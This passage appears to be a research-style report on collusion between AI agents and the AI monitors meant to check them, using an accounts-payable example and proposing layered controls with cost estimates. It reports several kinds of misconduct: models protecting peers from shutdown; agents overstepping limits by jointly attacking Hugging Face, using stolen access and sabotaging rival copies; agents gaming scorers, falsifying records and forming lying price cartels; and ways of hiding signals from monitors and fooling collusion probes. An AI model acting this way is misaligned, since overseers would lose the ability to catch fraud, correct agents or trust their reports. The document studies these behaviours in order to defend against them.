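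The agents worked in groups and could coordinate, so the 38.3% doesn't show what a monitor would do without communication. One agent described the shutdown as attempted murder, which also fits the role-play explanation. *ИИ иска право на самозащита*, a Bulgarian news report, relays the researchers' caution that the result does not mean AI has become conscious. They conclude that increasingly autonomous systems need safety mechanisms those systems cannot bypass.

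Several of the controls described earlier do little against such a monitor. Blocking side transfers doesn't help because the monitor gets nothing in return for protecting the agent. A second monitor may protect the agent for the same reason as the first. Rotation and deleting memories should help somewhat by removing a history of good relations, but the models also protected peers with a bad record. Audits deter only a monitor that behaves better when it expects to be checked, and announced audits will overstate how well such a monitor usually behaves.

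A better separation of duties has the monitor judge the invoice and someone else decide what happens to the agent, based on goods receipts and bank records as well as the monitor's verdicts. The program that matches invoices with receipts has no incentive to keep the agent running.

### Traits that pass through training data

Two models built from the same base model may share dispositions they got from it, even if neither gives any weight to what happens to the other. A model can also pick up a disposition later by training on another model's output, even if that output has no visible connection to the disposition. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

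*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue sequences of numbers. The resulting data never mentioned cats. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) a second model, the student, on this data. The student sometimes took on the obsession, naming the cat as its favourite animal and even answering in cat puns. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a small Qwen model. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in a small Gemma model.

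In the original experiments, the trait generally passed only when the teacher and the student had the same base model. A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows why the starting point matters. Let b be the weight that makes the model like cats, and suppose that the model's output on the number task is

a + 0.5b.

Both models start with a = b = 0. The teacher's b then rises to 1, which raises its output on the number task to 0.5. The student trains until its output is also 0.5. Standard training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, so the student's a rises twice as much as its b. It ends with a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, which means it has acquired a fifth of the teacher's preference for cats by training only on numbers.

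Now take a student with a different base model, in which the output on the same task happens to be a − 0.5b. Training it on the same numbers gives a = 0.4 and b = −0.2, so it likes cats less than before. The numbers carry the trait only to a model whose weights have a similar relation to one another. (In the cat experiment the teacher got its trait from an instruction rather than a changed weight, so the toy model shows only the principle.)

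The same reasoning holds for larger models, provided the changes are small. Let d be the difference between the teacher's weights and the common starting point, and let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each output. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is ηJᵀJd, where η sets the size of the step. The component of this step in the direction of d has the same sign as

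d · ηJᵀJd = η|Jd|²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves toward the teacher or sideways, but not away from it, whatever subject the data cover. The formula does not guarantee that the movement is large enough to matter.

How often it does matter is disputed. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by freezing a model's original weights and training a small set of additional ones. If subliminal learning is an artefact of this method, as the title of the 2026 paper asserts, a monitor whose developer retrained all its weights would be at less risk. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily settle the question for GPT models.

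### A monitor derived from the agent

A company might well train its monitor on the agent's work. The agent has already processed and explained thousands of invoices, and a monitor built from the same base model is cheap to make. What the monitor may pick up from the agent depends on how the two models are related.

| Relation of the monitor to the agent | What it may share with the agent | What would help |
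|---|---|---|
| Same model with other instructions | Every disposition that the instructions don't change | A monitor from another lineage |
| Same base model, separate later training | Dispositions of the base model | A monitor from another lineage |
| Same base model, trained on the agent's output | Those, and perhaps traits the agent acquired later | Training data that people or an unrelated model wrote |
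| Different base model, trained on the agent's output | Mainly what the text visibly teaches | Checking the labels against goods receipts |

Ordinary checks miss the case in the third row. It is worthwhile for an employee to confirm that every invoice in the training set was genuine and to delete any explanation that looks odd, but the number sequences in the cat experiment contained nothing odd for a reader to delete.

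The experiments show that this channel exists, but not how much a company processing invoices would lose through it. A liking for cats is far simpler than a disposition to approve certain false invoices, and a trait can pass between models without doing any harm. The channel is still enough to defeat some controls. If every monitor learned from the agent, rotating them or requiring a second approval adds little. Filtering messages comes too late, because the influence passed during training. The record of each monitor's lineage should therefore include the models that wrote its training data as well as its base model.

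### Focal points and superrationality

Two parties who cannot talk may still choose the same thing because it stands out. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a place or time. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such a choice a focal point.

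Two people who each pick one of ten options at random agree 10% of the time. If each picks the most prominent option with probability 0.8 and otherwise chooses evenly among the rest, they agree about 64% of the time. Two copies of one model would agree every time if they received the same question and their answers didn't vary between runs. A monitor that passes every false invoice soon attracts attention, so colluders could use this agreement to choose when to act.

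A focal point gives the parties a way to coordinate but not a reason to. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed a reason in a 1983 *Scientific American* column. Suppose the agent and the monitor each decide, without talking, whether to report the other. If both stay silent, each gets 3 points. If only one reports, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both report, each gets 1. In the usual analysis, each should report, because reporting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other stays silent, and 1 instead of 0 if the other reports.

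Hofstadter objected that two parties who reason in exactly the same way will reach the same answer. The only possible outcomes are then 3 each and 1 each, so both should stay silent. He called this reasoning superrationality. When he put a similar choice to 20 friends whom he expected to see the point, 14 defected, the equivalent of reporting, and 6 cooperated.

Similarity can also be a matter of degree. Let q be the probability that the other party makes the same choice, whichever choice that is, and let T be the payoff for being the only one to report. A superrational party compares 3q for silence with q + T(1 − q) for reporting. Silence is better when

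q > T / (T + 2).

| Payoff for the only reporter, T | Silence is better if the chance of choosing alike exceeds |
|---|---|
| 5 | 71% |
| 18 | 90% |
| 198 | 99% |

A larger reward for reporting therefore breaks up pairs that are merely similar, but never a pair that is certain to choose alike. In a human cartel, by contrast, each member fears that another will confess first. Monitors from different lineages probably have a lower q, so rewards should work better on them than on copies.

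Philosophers disagree about whether a party should reason this way. Some argue that the other party's choice is already fixed, or at least beyond influence, so a correlation with it gives no reason to stay silent. Others reply that the better choice is the one that reliably goes with the better outcome. To the company, how its models actually reason matters more than which view is right, and a trained model may follow neither view consistently.

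The agent and the monitor also face different questions, even if they are copies. The agent prepares a payment, while the monitor reads delivery records and has instructions to find faults. For superrationality to cause collusion, each would have to recognise that they face the same choice despite these differences, know that its counterpart is a copy, and prefer the colluding outcome. Hiding which model runs the agent prevents the monitor from knowing that the agent is a copy, at least if the monitor can't recognise the agent's writing.

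### Drexler's case and the replies

In *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022), Eric Drexler argued that AI systems with different training, knowledge and roles need not collude, and that a designer can arrange conditions that make collusion unlikely. He was disputing an assumption, made by many writers on AI safety, that highly capable systems would act as one group if set to check each other. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adapted from part of one of his earlier reports, he asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for a self-interested superintelligent system.

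If a deception requires 20 systems to stay silent and each independently does so 90% of the time, all 20 stay silent only 12% of the time. One report that the principal can verify is enough to expose the others. Drexler also argues that a system may answer questions about engineering better than any person and still have no lasting aims that a conspiracy could serve.

Critics reply that it is rash to expect a human designer's incentives to stop 20 systems much cleverer than people from cooperating if all of them would do better by it. The systems need not be alike or have the same aims. Suppose the agent's aim is to get a false invoice from supplier A paid, the monitor's is to get one from supplier B paid, and neither aim is affected by the other invoice. Both gain if both invoices are paid. A deal is impossible only when one party loses whatever the other gains, and giving two models exactly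 opposed aims would take more control over their aims than developers have. These critics also argue that such systems could predict one another well enough to cooperate without messages, each on condition that the others would do the same.

Drexler answers that the critics should state their assumptions, because a general appeal to cleverness doesn't show that every arrangement must fail. Comparing the premises of the two positions shows where they differ.

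| Question | Answer that Drexler's argument needs | Answer that the critics need |
|---|---|---|
| Do the systems value anything beyond their own task? | No, or too little to risk exposure | Yes, and collusion serves it |
| Can they predict each other without messages? | Poorly, if training and information differ | Well enough for each to rely on the others |
| Are their choices independent? | Enough that one is likely to report | No, the same reasoning leads all of them to silence |
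| Can the principal verify a report? | Yes | No, or the report comes too late |

In the peer-preservation experiments, which bear on the first question, the models acted as though the peer's survival mattered, even though they had no assigned goal that it would serve. A narrow role therefore doesn't guarantee narrow concerns, and the company should test whether a model's concerns are narrow instead of assuming they are. However, models that threaten their subordinates do not look like members of a united group.

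Capability affects the second question most. Some of Drexler's critics accept that relatively weak systems could remain uncooperative, and their only doubt is whether they could do anything important enough. That doubt matters little in accounts payable, because the company doesn't need a superintelligent monitor to notice a missing delivery. It could choose a monitor that reads documents well but isn't the most capable model on sale.

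The number of systems and the design of the group also matter. One intermediate view is that Drexler is right about large, carefully designed groups, but that two very capable systems in an otherwise unconstrained game would probably end up colluding. The invoice company has only an agent and two monitors, so it gets little protection from numbers. Its advantage is in the last row of the table, because it can check a report against the goods receipts before it pays. A company whose work leaves no independent record would have to rely much more on the first three answers.

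## Collusion through communication and repeated dealing

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but the agents shared an internal service that was not designed to keep its users apart. About 1,200 of them used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files over five days. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

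Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report what they found in six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They believed an automated scorer would reject any shortcut, and they hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 21 in helping their peers (an agent could have several motives). The agents were wrong about the scorer, which OpenAI had not set up to make the check they expected.

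Agents rarely made explicit trades. They mostly helped each other without getting anything in return, and some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task so that the others could learn from the result. This resembles the earlier extension of Tirole's model in which the monitor values the agent's gain and blocking side transfers makes no difference. But the agents may also have taken messages from other agents as instructions. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI believes training agents to work under another agent's direction played an important part.

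### Who objected

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few hesitated on ethical grounds, but most carried on with it. The investigators describe one that refused to take part because it had concluded that the activity was malicious. Another avoided actions that could have disrupted Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen access. A third asked the group whether it should email a real researcher to request data, and complied when a fourth vetoed the idea as manipulation.

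Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that alerted one. Some thought reporting was not their job, some saw no way to do it, and some raised their concern with the other agents instead. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had even a 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance of complete silence would have been about six in a million, so their choices were clearly not independent. About 95% of the participants were instances of a single research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. A group like this one gives little support to Drexler's argument that somebody in a large group will talk.

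However, the 90% figure does not apply to agents in general. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, and only a small share of the agents in the test took part. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring systems for these tests, so the incident is little evidence of how a working monitor would have behaved.

Other cases have been reported. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, that traded answers to a timed test on an abandoned German wiki. Volunteers soon found more sites like it. Anderson adds that the UK's AI Security Institute saw instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinate across test runs.

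Contact alone doesn't seem to be enough for agents to collude. The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void* reports on a study of Moltbook, an open forum for AI agents. After an agent commented on another's post, its own later posts did not become more like that post. The agents on OpenAI's message board, unlike those on Moltbook, shared an obstacle that each had a reason to get past.

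### An investigation that relied on a participant

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used for about 5% of the attackers. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators did not catch it lying but say they could not rule this out.

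This matters most for findings that depend on judgement, such as how many agents objected or tried to deceive people, and less for a count of messages. The invoice company could make the same mistake by asking a copy of the agent to review the agent's logs after a suspicious payment.

The company could copy the investigators' check for missing evidence. The first 285 or so transcripts the investigators received covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. After OpenAI supplied a much larger set, they drew 100 messages at random and traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them. An assessor could likewise draw 100 payments from the bank statement and look for each one in the company's log. If only 30 were there, most of the evidence would be missing.

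They also found that in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. These appeared to be tests, but a record that an agent can alter is not independent of that agent.

Deleting memories and changing pseudonyms both look like weaker controls after this incident. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, when it replaced the shared service after a security problem. It launched new agents the next day, and within about 20 hours some were exchanging messages again. Deleting memories therefore does little if the next agents are just as inclined to look for each other and still have a shared space. Changing pseudonyms, which Idowu and colleagues suggest, may not help either, because the agents chose lasting names and some began to sign their messages so that others could verify the sender.

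The company gets more protection by keeping the monitors off any service the agent can write to, and by testing this by leaving a harmless note as the agent and trying to read it as a monitor. It should also use a program to check shared services for traffic that no task explains. OpenAI began investigating the earlier activity only after its volume caused an outage. A way to report to a human would remove one of the agents' reasons for silence, but on this evidence it would not be enough, because hardly any of them considered reporting.

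### Prices that rise without a message

Blocking messages does not prevent coordination between parties that can see each other's actions. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate, but after long trial and error they charged more than they would have under competition. When one cut its price, the others cut theirs too, then gradually returned to the high price.

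Language models start colluding much faster. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), between three and eight agents sold the same goods, paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that a price war would reduce everyone's margin. These agents did not need to discover collusion by experiment, probably because their training data contain plenty about price wars.

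When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but identical prices are weaker evidence than an explicit agreement, because sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price under fierce competition, with hardly any profit. The markup over the wholesale price of 10 would help distinguish collusion from competition, but Anthropic does not report it for this version.

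Economists have a simple condition for when a high price can last. Suppose n sellers share a total profit M in each round, and after every round there is a probability δ that the game continues. A seller that undercuts the others takes nearly all of M once, and the price war that follows leaves everyone with nothing. Keeping to the high price is at least as good if

(M/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ M, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

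To sustain collusion, two sellers need at least a 50% chance of another round, three need 67% and eight need 87.5%. Collusion is therefore harder to sustain in larger groups. Consistent with this, Keppo and colleagues found in 2025 that larger and more varied groups of language models colluded less.

Training also affects whether models collude. Anderson recounts that in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business contest between AI agents, Claude models formed illegal cartels and lied after Anthropic had trained them to resist exploitation by other agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left out some of that training for Opus 4.8. A company that switches to a new version of a model should repeat any collusion tests, even if the supplier describes the new version as safer.

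### From sellers to an agent and its monitor

An agent and its monitor resemble a cartel in that they deal with each other again and again. In other respects their positions differ.

| | Competing sellers | Agent and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains by going along | Every seller | The agent, and the monitor only if something rewards approval |
| What a cheat does | Cuts its price | Refuses a false invoice, or withholds a favour |
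| How the other side punishes it | Cuts prices too | Sends worse paperwork, or refuses honest invoices |
| What an outsider can compare | Price with cost | Payment with goods receipt |

The difference in the first row matters most. Sellers in a market profit from a high price whatever anyone intends, whereas the company decides what its monitor gains from approving an invoice. A monitor rewarded only for correct verdicts lacks most of the sellers' motive to collude, but scoring it on speed restores that motive.

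Repeated dealing could let an agent punish a monitor for refusing an invoice. Suppose tidy paperwork saves the monitor one point of effort on each invoice, and the agent responds to a refusal by sending only untidy paperwork from then on. If there is a 90% chance after each invoice that the two will deal again, the monitor can expect 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 more invoices from this agent, so it loses 9 points by refusing one. The company would have to reward a correct refusal with more than 9 points to outweigh that loss. If the company drew the monitor from a pool of ten each time, this monitor would see only a tenth of the later invoices, and its loss from refusing would fall to 0.9 points.

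This assumes that a monitor's choices take into account its own effort and future rounds. Calvano's programs had such incentives because they kept learning from their profits. A language model that is no longer being trained may not have them, although Anthropic's sellers behaved as if they did once instructed to maximise profit. The pricing experiments are therefore a good reason to remove speed and approval rates from a monitor's instructions, but they are weak evidence that a monitor without such incentives would come to collude.

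Random pairing, suitable rewards and checking payments against receipts all help against tacit coordination. Filtering messages does nothing, because the only signals are the invoices and verdicts, which the company needs.

### Agents that review each other

A monitor has a stronger motive to collude if the party it is judging will later judge its work. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) simulates this situation at a scientific conference. Fifty language-model agents, including two rings of five allies, write papers and review each other's. A reviewer may be allowed to give an ally's paper the top score or to mark a rival's paper down by two levels. The conference audits each such deviation with 1% probability and suspends any reviewer it catches for two rounds.

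Under these rules the expected penalty is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 rounds of participation. A reviewer that cares only about its own success should therefore inflate an ally's score whenever it expects the returned favour to be worth more than that. Auditing every tenth deviation would raise the expected penalty to 0.2 rounds. Ring members in the simulation are told that they belong to an alliance, so the results show how allies behave but not whether alliances form.

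*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* cites Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in which agents that reviewed each other's work began to collude without being asked to.

The invoice company avoids most of this by never letting the agent judge a monitor's work. It could lose that protection without noticing if it ran a second process in which the invoice monitor drafted purchase orders and the invoice agent checked them. Each would then approve the other's work, but a conflict matrix covering only one of the processes would not show the problem. The assessor should therefore look for such loops across the whole company. If the company cannot remove a loop, rotation helps partially, but adding a second reviewer from the same loop does not help.

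### Copies that fight, and then settle

If the danger is that agents cooperate too readily, the company might consider giving them opposed goals. Anthropic tested something close to this by telling three instances of the same model to convert the same software to three different programming languages. None knew about the others at first. The agents soon began to sabotage rivals running on the same model as themselves, for example by disabling their accounts, and this happened with every model tested.

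The outcome depended on the model. Each model ran 120 episodes. Most of those with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force or never settled, while 98% of those with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In several of these truces, the agents held a contest between the languages, and the losers gave up the task their user had set them. The Rust agent had looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

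A truce is often what the principal would want, and some agents asked for a human to step in. But an agent that will drop its instructions because of a deal with another agent is a poor check on that agent. If the company tells its agent to get invoices paid and its monitor to find faults, a capable pair might settle on a rule that suits them both, such as letting through any invoice below $500. This is another reason to send every disagreement to someone outside the pair. The company should also run an audit if disagreements suddenly fall.

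Copies can also coordinate on something that hurts them all. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents played a repeated version of Hofstadter's dilemma and could talk to each other. As Hofstadter expected of similar reasoners, they all adopted the same strategy, but they defected at the same moment, which badly reduced their rewards.

### When monitors talk to each other

Monitors that discuss a bad invoice may let it through without colluding. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. Facts given to all four agents favoured the wrong option, while facts given to only one agent favoured the right one. After discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time.

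Suppose the company has four monitors and only one reads the goods receipts. An invoice matches its order but has no receipt, so the other three see nothing wrong. If the four discuss it and vote, the missing receipt may never come up, or the other three may outvote the monitor that noticed it. The earlier rules avoid this problem because each monitor gives its verdict separately and a single refusal is binding.

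Monitors also tend to believe what other agents tell them. In another experiment, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a careful agent could work out which scout was lying. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Nobody had warned the agents that a source might be unreliable. The company can warn its monitors and give them records to check the agent's claims against, such as the warehouse's own count of a delivery.

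Anderson recommends that monitors always be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from different families. He also warns that adding another language model as a grader won't solve the problem if agents earn high rewards for the bad behaviour, since they would have an incentive to hide it from the grader. Language models can conceal information in ordinary-looking text, so a monitor that reads only the conversation could in principle always miss something.

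### Detectors that recognise the instruction

Some researchers have therefore tried to detect collusion inside the models using probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity while it writes and give it a suspicion score. Published probes seemed almost perfect at telling colluding groups from honest ones, but in those tests every colluder had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could have succeeded by recognising the instruction.

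The look-alike groups in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* make it possible to check this, because some of their agents received the same instruction and refused it. The table gives the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen colluder above a randomly chosen agent from the comparison group. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect probe would give 1.

| Probe | Comparison group | Score |
|---|---|---|
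| Published method | Agents that refused | 0.46 |
| Improved probe, trained with refusers as examples | Agents that refused | 1.00 |
| The same probe, with the instruction removed from what the model reads | Agents that refused | 0.61 |
| Probe trained on agents' own free choices, instruction removed | Agents that refused | 0.73 |

The improved probe looks perfect when the instruction to collude is present, but its performance falls when the researchers remove it. The probe also flagged 59% of the episodes in which agents received the instruction but did not act on it. A different published detector, which the researchers rebuilt, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. Removing the instruction gives the probe unfamiliar input, which may explain some of the fall, and the fall was smaller with two other models and on a second task, but most of the signal still seems to come from the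 instruction.

Testing a detector too late can also make it look better than it is. A rule that only looks for votes for the colluders' option scores 0.99 when tested after the vote but detects nothing before it. The invoice company would get a similarly misleading result if it tested a detector on false invoices that both monitors had already approved. Reading the public discussion doesn't help much before the vote, because in 57% of attempts no colluder had argued for the chosen option in public. The researchers' best detector based on public positions caught 5% of attempts, with false alarms on 1% of honest episodes.

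At the same 1% false alarm rate, the probe trained on free choices caught 45% of attempts. If it did equally well at a company with 10,000 honest invoices a month and 20 collusive ones, it would raise about 100 false alarms and nine correct ones. That would be quite useful in accounts payable, where checking an invoice with the warehouse costs about $10. It would be much less useful for work that leaves no independent record, because nobody could tell the correct alarms from the false ones. The false alarm rate would probably also be higher than 1%, since it rose to between 2.5% and 4% when the researchers moved the improved probe between their two tasks.

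If a fraudulent supplier hides an order to collude in an invoice, a probe that recognises instructions could reveal that the agent or a monitor has read it. The alarm would also go off for a monitor that read the order and refused, so the company should look for the source of the order before replacing the agent or a monitor. Probes need access to a model's internal activity, which companies that rent a closed model over the internet don't have.

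The researchers also trained a colluding goal into some agents, so no instruction mentioned it. The improved probe ranked these agents above honest ones almost perfectly (0.995), but at its usual threshold it also flagged 21% to 28% of the honest groups. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms in this test but caught only 14% of the colluding groups.

Neither result establishes what would happen when agents start colluding on their own. On the episodes that Shi and colleagues released, the researchers' probe did no better than guessing, while a simple word-counting program scored 0.89 because those agents discussed their collusion openly. The invoice company should therefore also monitor its agents' messages, even though a careful colluder would leave no evidence in them.

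## Combining the controls and testing the result

No detector would catch every collusive payment, so the invoice company needs a design that limits losses even when its monitors fail. The design below combines the controls from earlier sections. Its volumes, error rates and costs are assumptions, which a real company would replace with its own figures.

### The assembled design

Suppose 10,000 genuine invoices arrive each month. Of these, 100 are for more than $50,000, 200 come from new suppliers or list a changed bank account, and 9,700 are routine. About 1,000 of the routine invoices are for services, so they have no goods receipt. Another 20 invoices are false, and each is for $8,000 and looks routine.

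| Duty | Who performs it | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | The AI agent | Cannot create orders, receipts or suppliers |
| Approving | Monitors from three lineages, none of them the agent's, and a person for 300 payments | Cannot see another verdict before recording their own |
| Paying | A short program | Needs every required approval and a matching record |
| Logging | A second program | Can add entries but not change them |
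| Reviewing | A person outside the accounts team | Cannot approve payments or change the monitors |

After the agent submits a routine invoice, the payment program randomly picks two of the three monitor lineages, and both must approve. A payment above $50,000 needs approval from all three lineages and the human approver. For a new supplier or a changed bank account, two monitors and the human approver must approve, and the human phones the supplier before deciding. Any single refusal puts the payment on hold.

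If one lineage colludes with the agent, an honest monitor still examines every invoice. If two collude, a false routine invoice has a one-in-three chance of reaching both of them, but a large one always reaches the third as well. The company also replaces the human approver and the reviewer on random dates.

One monitor reads the purchase order and the supplier's price history, and the other reads the delivery note and the supplier's file. The company tells both that it pays only for goods that arrived. Only the payment program uses the goods receipt, so the company can compare the monitors' verdicts with a record they have not seen. For services, the manager who ordered the work has to confirm that it was done.

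IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need human approval. It also describes requiring that approval only for payments above a set amount, which is closer to this design. In one of its case studies, an agent at the software company Dayos resolves 60% of internal IT requests without an engineer. Dayos allows this because it can undo those actions, whereas the invoice company may never recover a payment.

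Another case study suggests a limit that would hold even if every monitor colluded. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, gives its payroll agent a new credential for each monthly run. The credential limits which records the agent can use and how much it can transfer, and secure hardware enforces both limits. The invoice company could similarly cap the monthly total for each supplier and let only the human approver raise the cap.

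### Cost in hours, delay and false alarms

Suppose each monitor flags 2% of honest invoices, independently of the others, and the receipt check delays 3% of honest invoices for goods because receipts are late or mistyped.

| Work | Cases a month | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval before payment | 300 | 8 | 40 |
| Clearing invoices that a monitor flagged | 384 | 10 | 64 |
| Clearing receipt mismatches | 261 | 10 | 43.5 |
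| Audits after payment | 400 | 15 | 100 |
| Preparing planted false invoices | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Investigating real false invoices | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Total | | | 262.5 |

At $60 an hour, this work costs about $15,800 a month. If a flagged invoice waits one working day and a human approval takes two, about 9% of honest invoices wait at least a day, but the average delay over all invoices is about one working hour.

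The next table compares this design with a single monitor that misses 10% of false invoices. In the full design, the two monitors' errors have a correlation of 0.25, so 3.25% of false invoices get past both. The receipts and managers' confirmations stop 90% of false invoices, whether or not the monitors catch them.

| Monthly cost | One monitor | Full design |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $2,500 | $15,800 |
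| Losses if the monitors are honest | $16,000 | $520 |
| Losses if every monitor colludes with the agent | $160,000 | $16,000 |

If the monitors are honest, the full design costs only about $2,200 a month less than the single monitor. Most of its value comes from protecting against collusion, so a company that thought collusion very unlikely could reasonably choose a cheaper design for small payments.

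The $16,000 figure is optimistic because a colluding agent would choose the invoices with the weakest records. If it submitted only false service invoices and the managers confirmed them all without looking, the audits would be the only protection left. If the company spread its 400 audits evenly over all routine invoices and each audit had an 80% chance of detecting a bad payment, it would on average first catch the agent at about the 30th false invoice, after losses of some $240,000.

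The company should instead use 300 of the audits on the 1,000 service invoices and 100 on the rest. Each false service invoice then has a 24% chance of being caught. On average, the company would catch about the fourth one, after losing about $33,000. This works only if the reviewer finishes each audit within a day or so, since a colluding agent could submit all 20 false invoices before a monthly report appeared.

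### What three monitors add

A false invoice for more than $50,000 has to get past monitors from all three lineages. If each monitor misses 10% of false invoices and their errors are independent, all three will miss 0.1³, or 0.1%, of these invoices.

Some invoices are harder than others, however. A beta-binomial model allows for this by giving each invoice its own probability of fooling a monitor, drawn from a beta distribution. The monitors then err independently on that invoice. For an average miss rate p and a correlation ρ, the distribution has parameters

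a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ,

and the probability that all three monitors miss is

a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × (a + 2)/(a + b + 2).

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, a is 0.1 and b is 0.9, so the chance that all three monitors miss a false invoice is 0.10 × 0.55 × 0.70, or about 3.9%. The first monitor misses 10% of the false invoices, the second misses 55% of those, and the third misses 70% of the ones the first two missed. The miss rate rises because each miss makes it more likely that the invoice is hard to catch.

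In the next table, the records again stop 90% of false invoices and the human approver stops 80% of the remainder.

| Monitors | All three approve | Also passes the records | Also passes the human approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.002% |
| Correlation 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Correlation 0.25 | 1.5% | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Correlation 0.5 | 3.9% | 0.39% | 0.08% |
| All three collude | 100% | 10% | 2% |

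The last two columns assume that the records and the human approver fail independently, but a receipt good enough to fool the program might also fool a person. The 3.9% is also uncertain, because three monitors with 10% miss rates and pairwise correlations of 0.5 could jointly miss anything from 1% to 5.5%, depending on how their errors overlap.

If all three monitors collude, a false invoice for $2 million still has a 2% chance of getting through, which is an expected loss of $40,000. Adding a fourth monitor that also colluded would not change the expected loss, but a second person who checked the delivery independently would cut it to $8,000.

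### Which control affects which channel

The table shows what each control does to five ways in which the agent and its monitors could come to act together.

| Channel | Divided duties | Separate verdicts, no messages | Random draw of monitors | Different lineages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with side transfers | Raises cost: more parties must agree | Raises cost: only invoices can carry a signal | Raises cost: a favour may never be returned | Raises cost: an offer may not work on every model |
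| Habits from repeated dealing | Raises cost: the agent's team cannot reward fast approval | Unchanged: the invoices and verdicts are the signals | Raises cost: each pair meets less often | Raises cost: each model may form different habits |
| Shared disposition from one lineage | Unchanged: a new role does not change the model | Unchanged: no message is needed | Unchanged: another copy has the same disposition | Blocks, unless the products share a base model or training data |
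| Protecting the agent from shutdown | Raises cost: the monitor's verdict alone cannot retire the agent | Unchanged: the monitor acts on its own | Raises cost: there is less shared history | Unchanged: models from several developers did this |
| Hidden instruction in an invoice | Raises cost: a misled monitor cannot pay anyone | Unchanged: every monitor reads the invoice | Unchanged: any monitor drawn will read it | Raises cost: it may not mislead every model |

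The hidden instruction is an example of a wider danger Anderson describes, in which something in a shared environment makes many agents misbehave at once.

Random draws help against habits only if the company also clears the monitors' memories. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) suggests rewording messages between agents to remove covert signals, but notes that this blocks many of them, not all. Replacing free text with fixed fields, such as a supplier number and an amount, leaves less room for a signal.

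The table leaves out the goods receipt and the audits because they work the same way against every channel, limiting the loss without stopping the parties from colluding.

### Tests before the system handles money

The company should first run all three monitors on 1,000 false invoices whose labels it has checked. To be 95% confident that all three would miss fewer than 1% of false invoices, it can accept at most four invoices that all three miss. Monitors with a joint miss rate of 0.2% would pass this test about 95% of the time, but at a rate of 0.5% they would pass only 44% of the time. The monitors in the example would almost certainly pass if their errors were independent and almost certainly fail if their errors had a correlation of 0.25.

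The next test checks whether a monitor's verdict depends on who is said to have prepared the invoice. The company gives the monitor the same 500 false invoices three times, labeled first as the work of an employee, then of the monitor's own model, then of another developer's model. Suppose the monitor approves 25 invoices only when they carry its own model's name and 5 only when they carry an employee's. If the label made no difference, the 30 changed verdicts should split roughly evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would occur by chance only about once in 3,000 tests.

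A monitor might also recognise its own model's writing and ignore the label. To check this, the company can have an employee, the monitor's model and another model each write an explanation for every invoice. It can then test the monitor on all nine combinations of writer and label.

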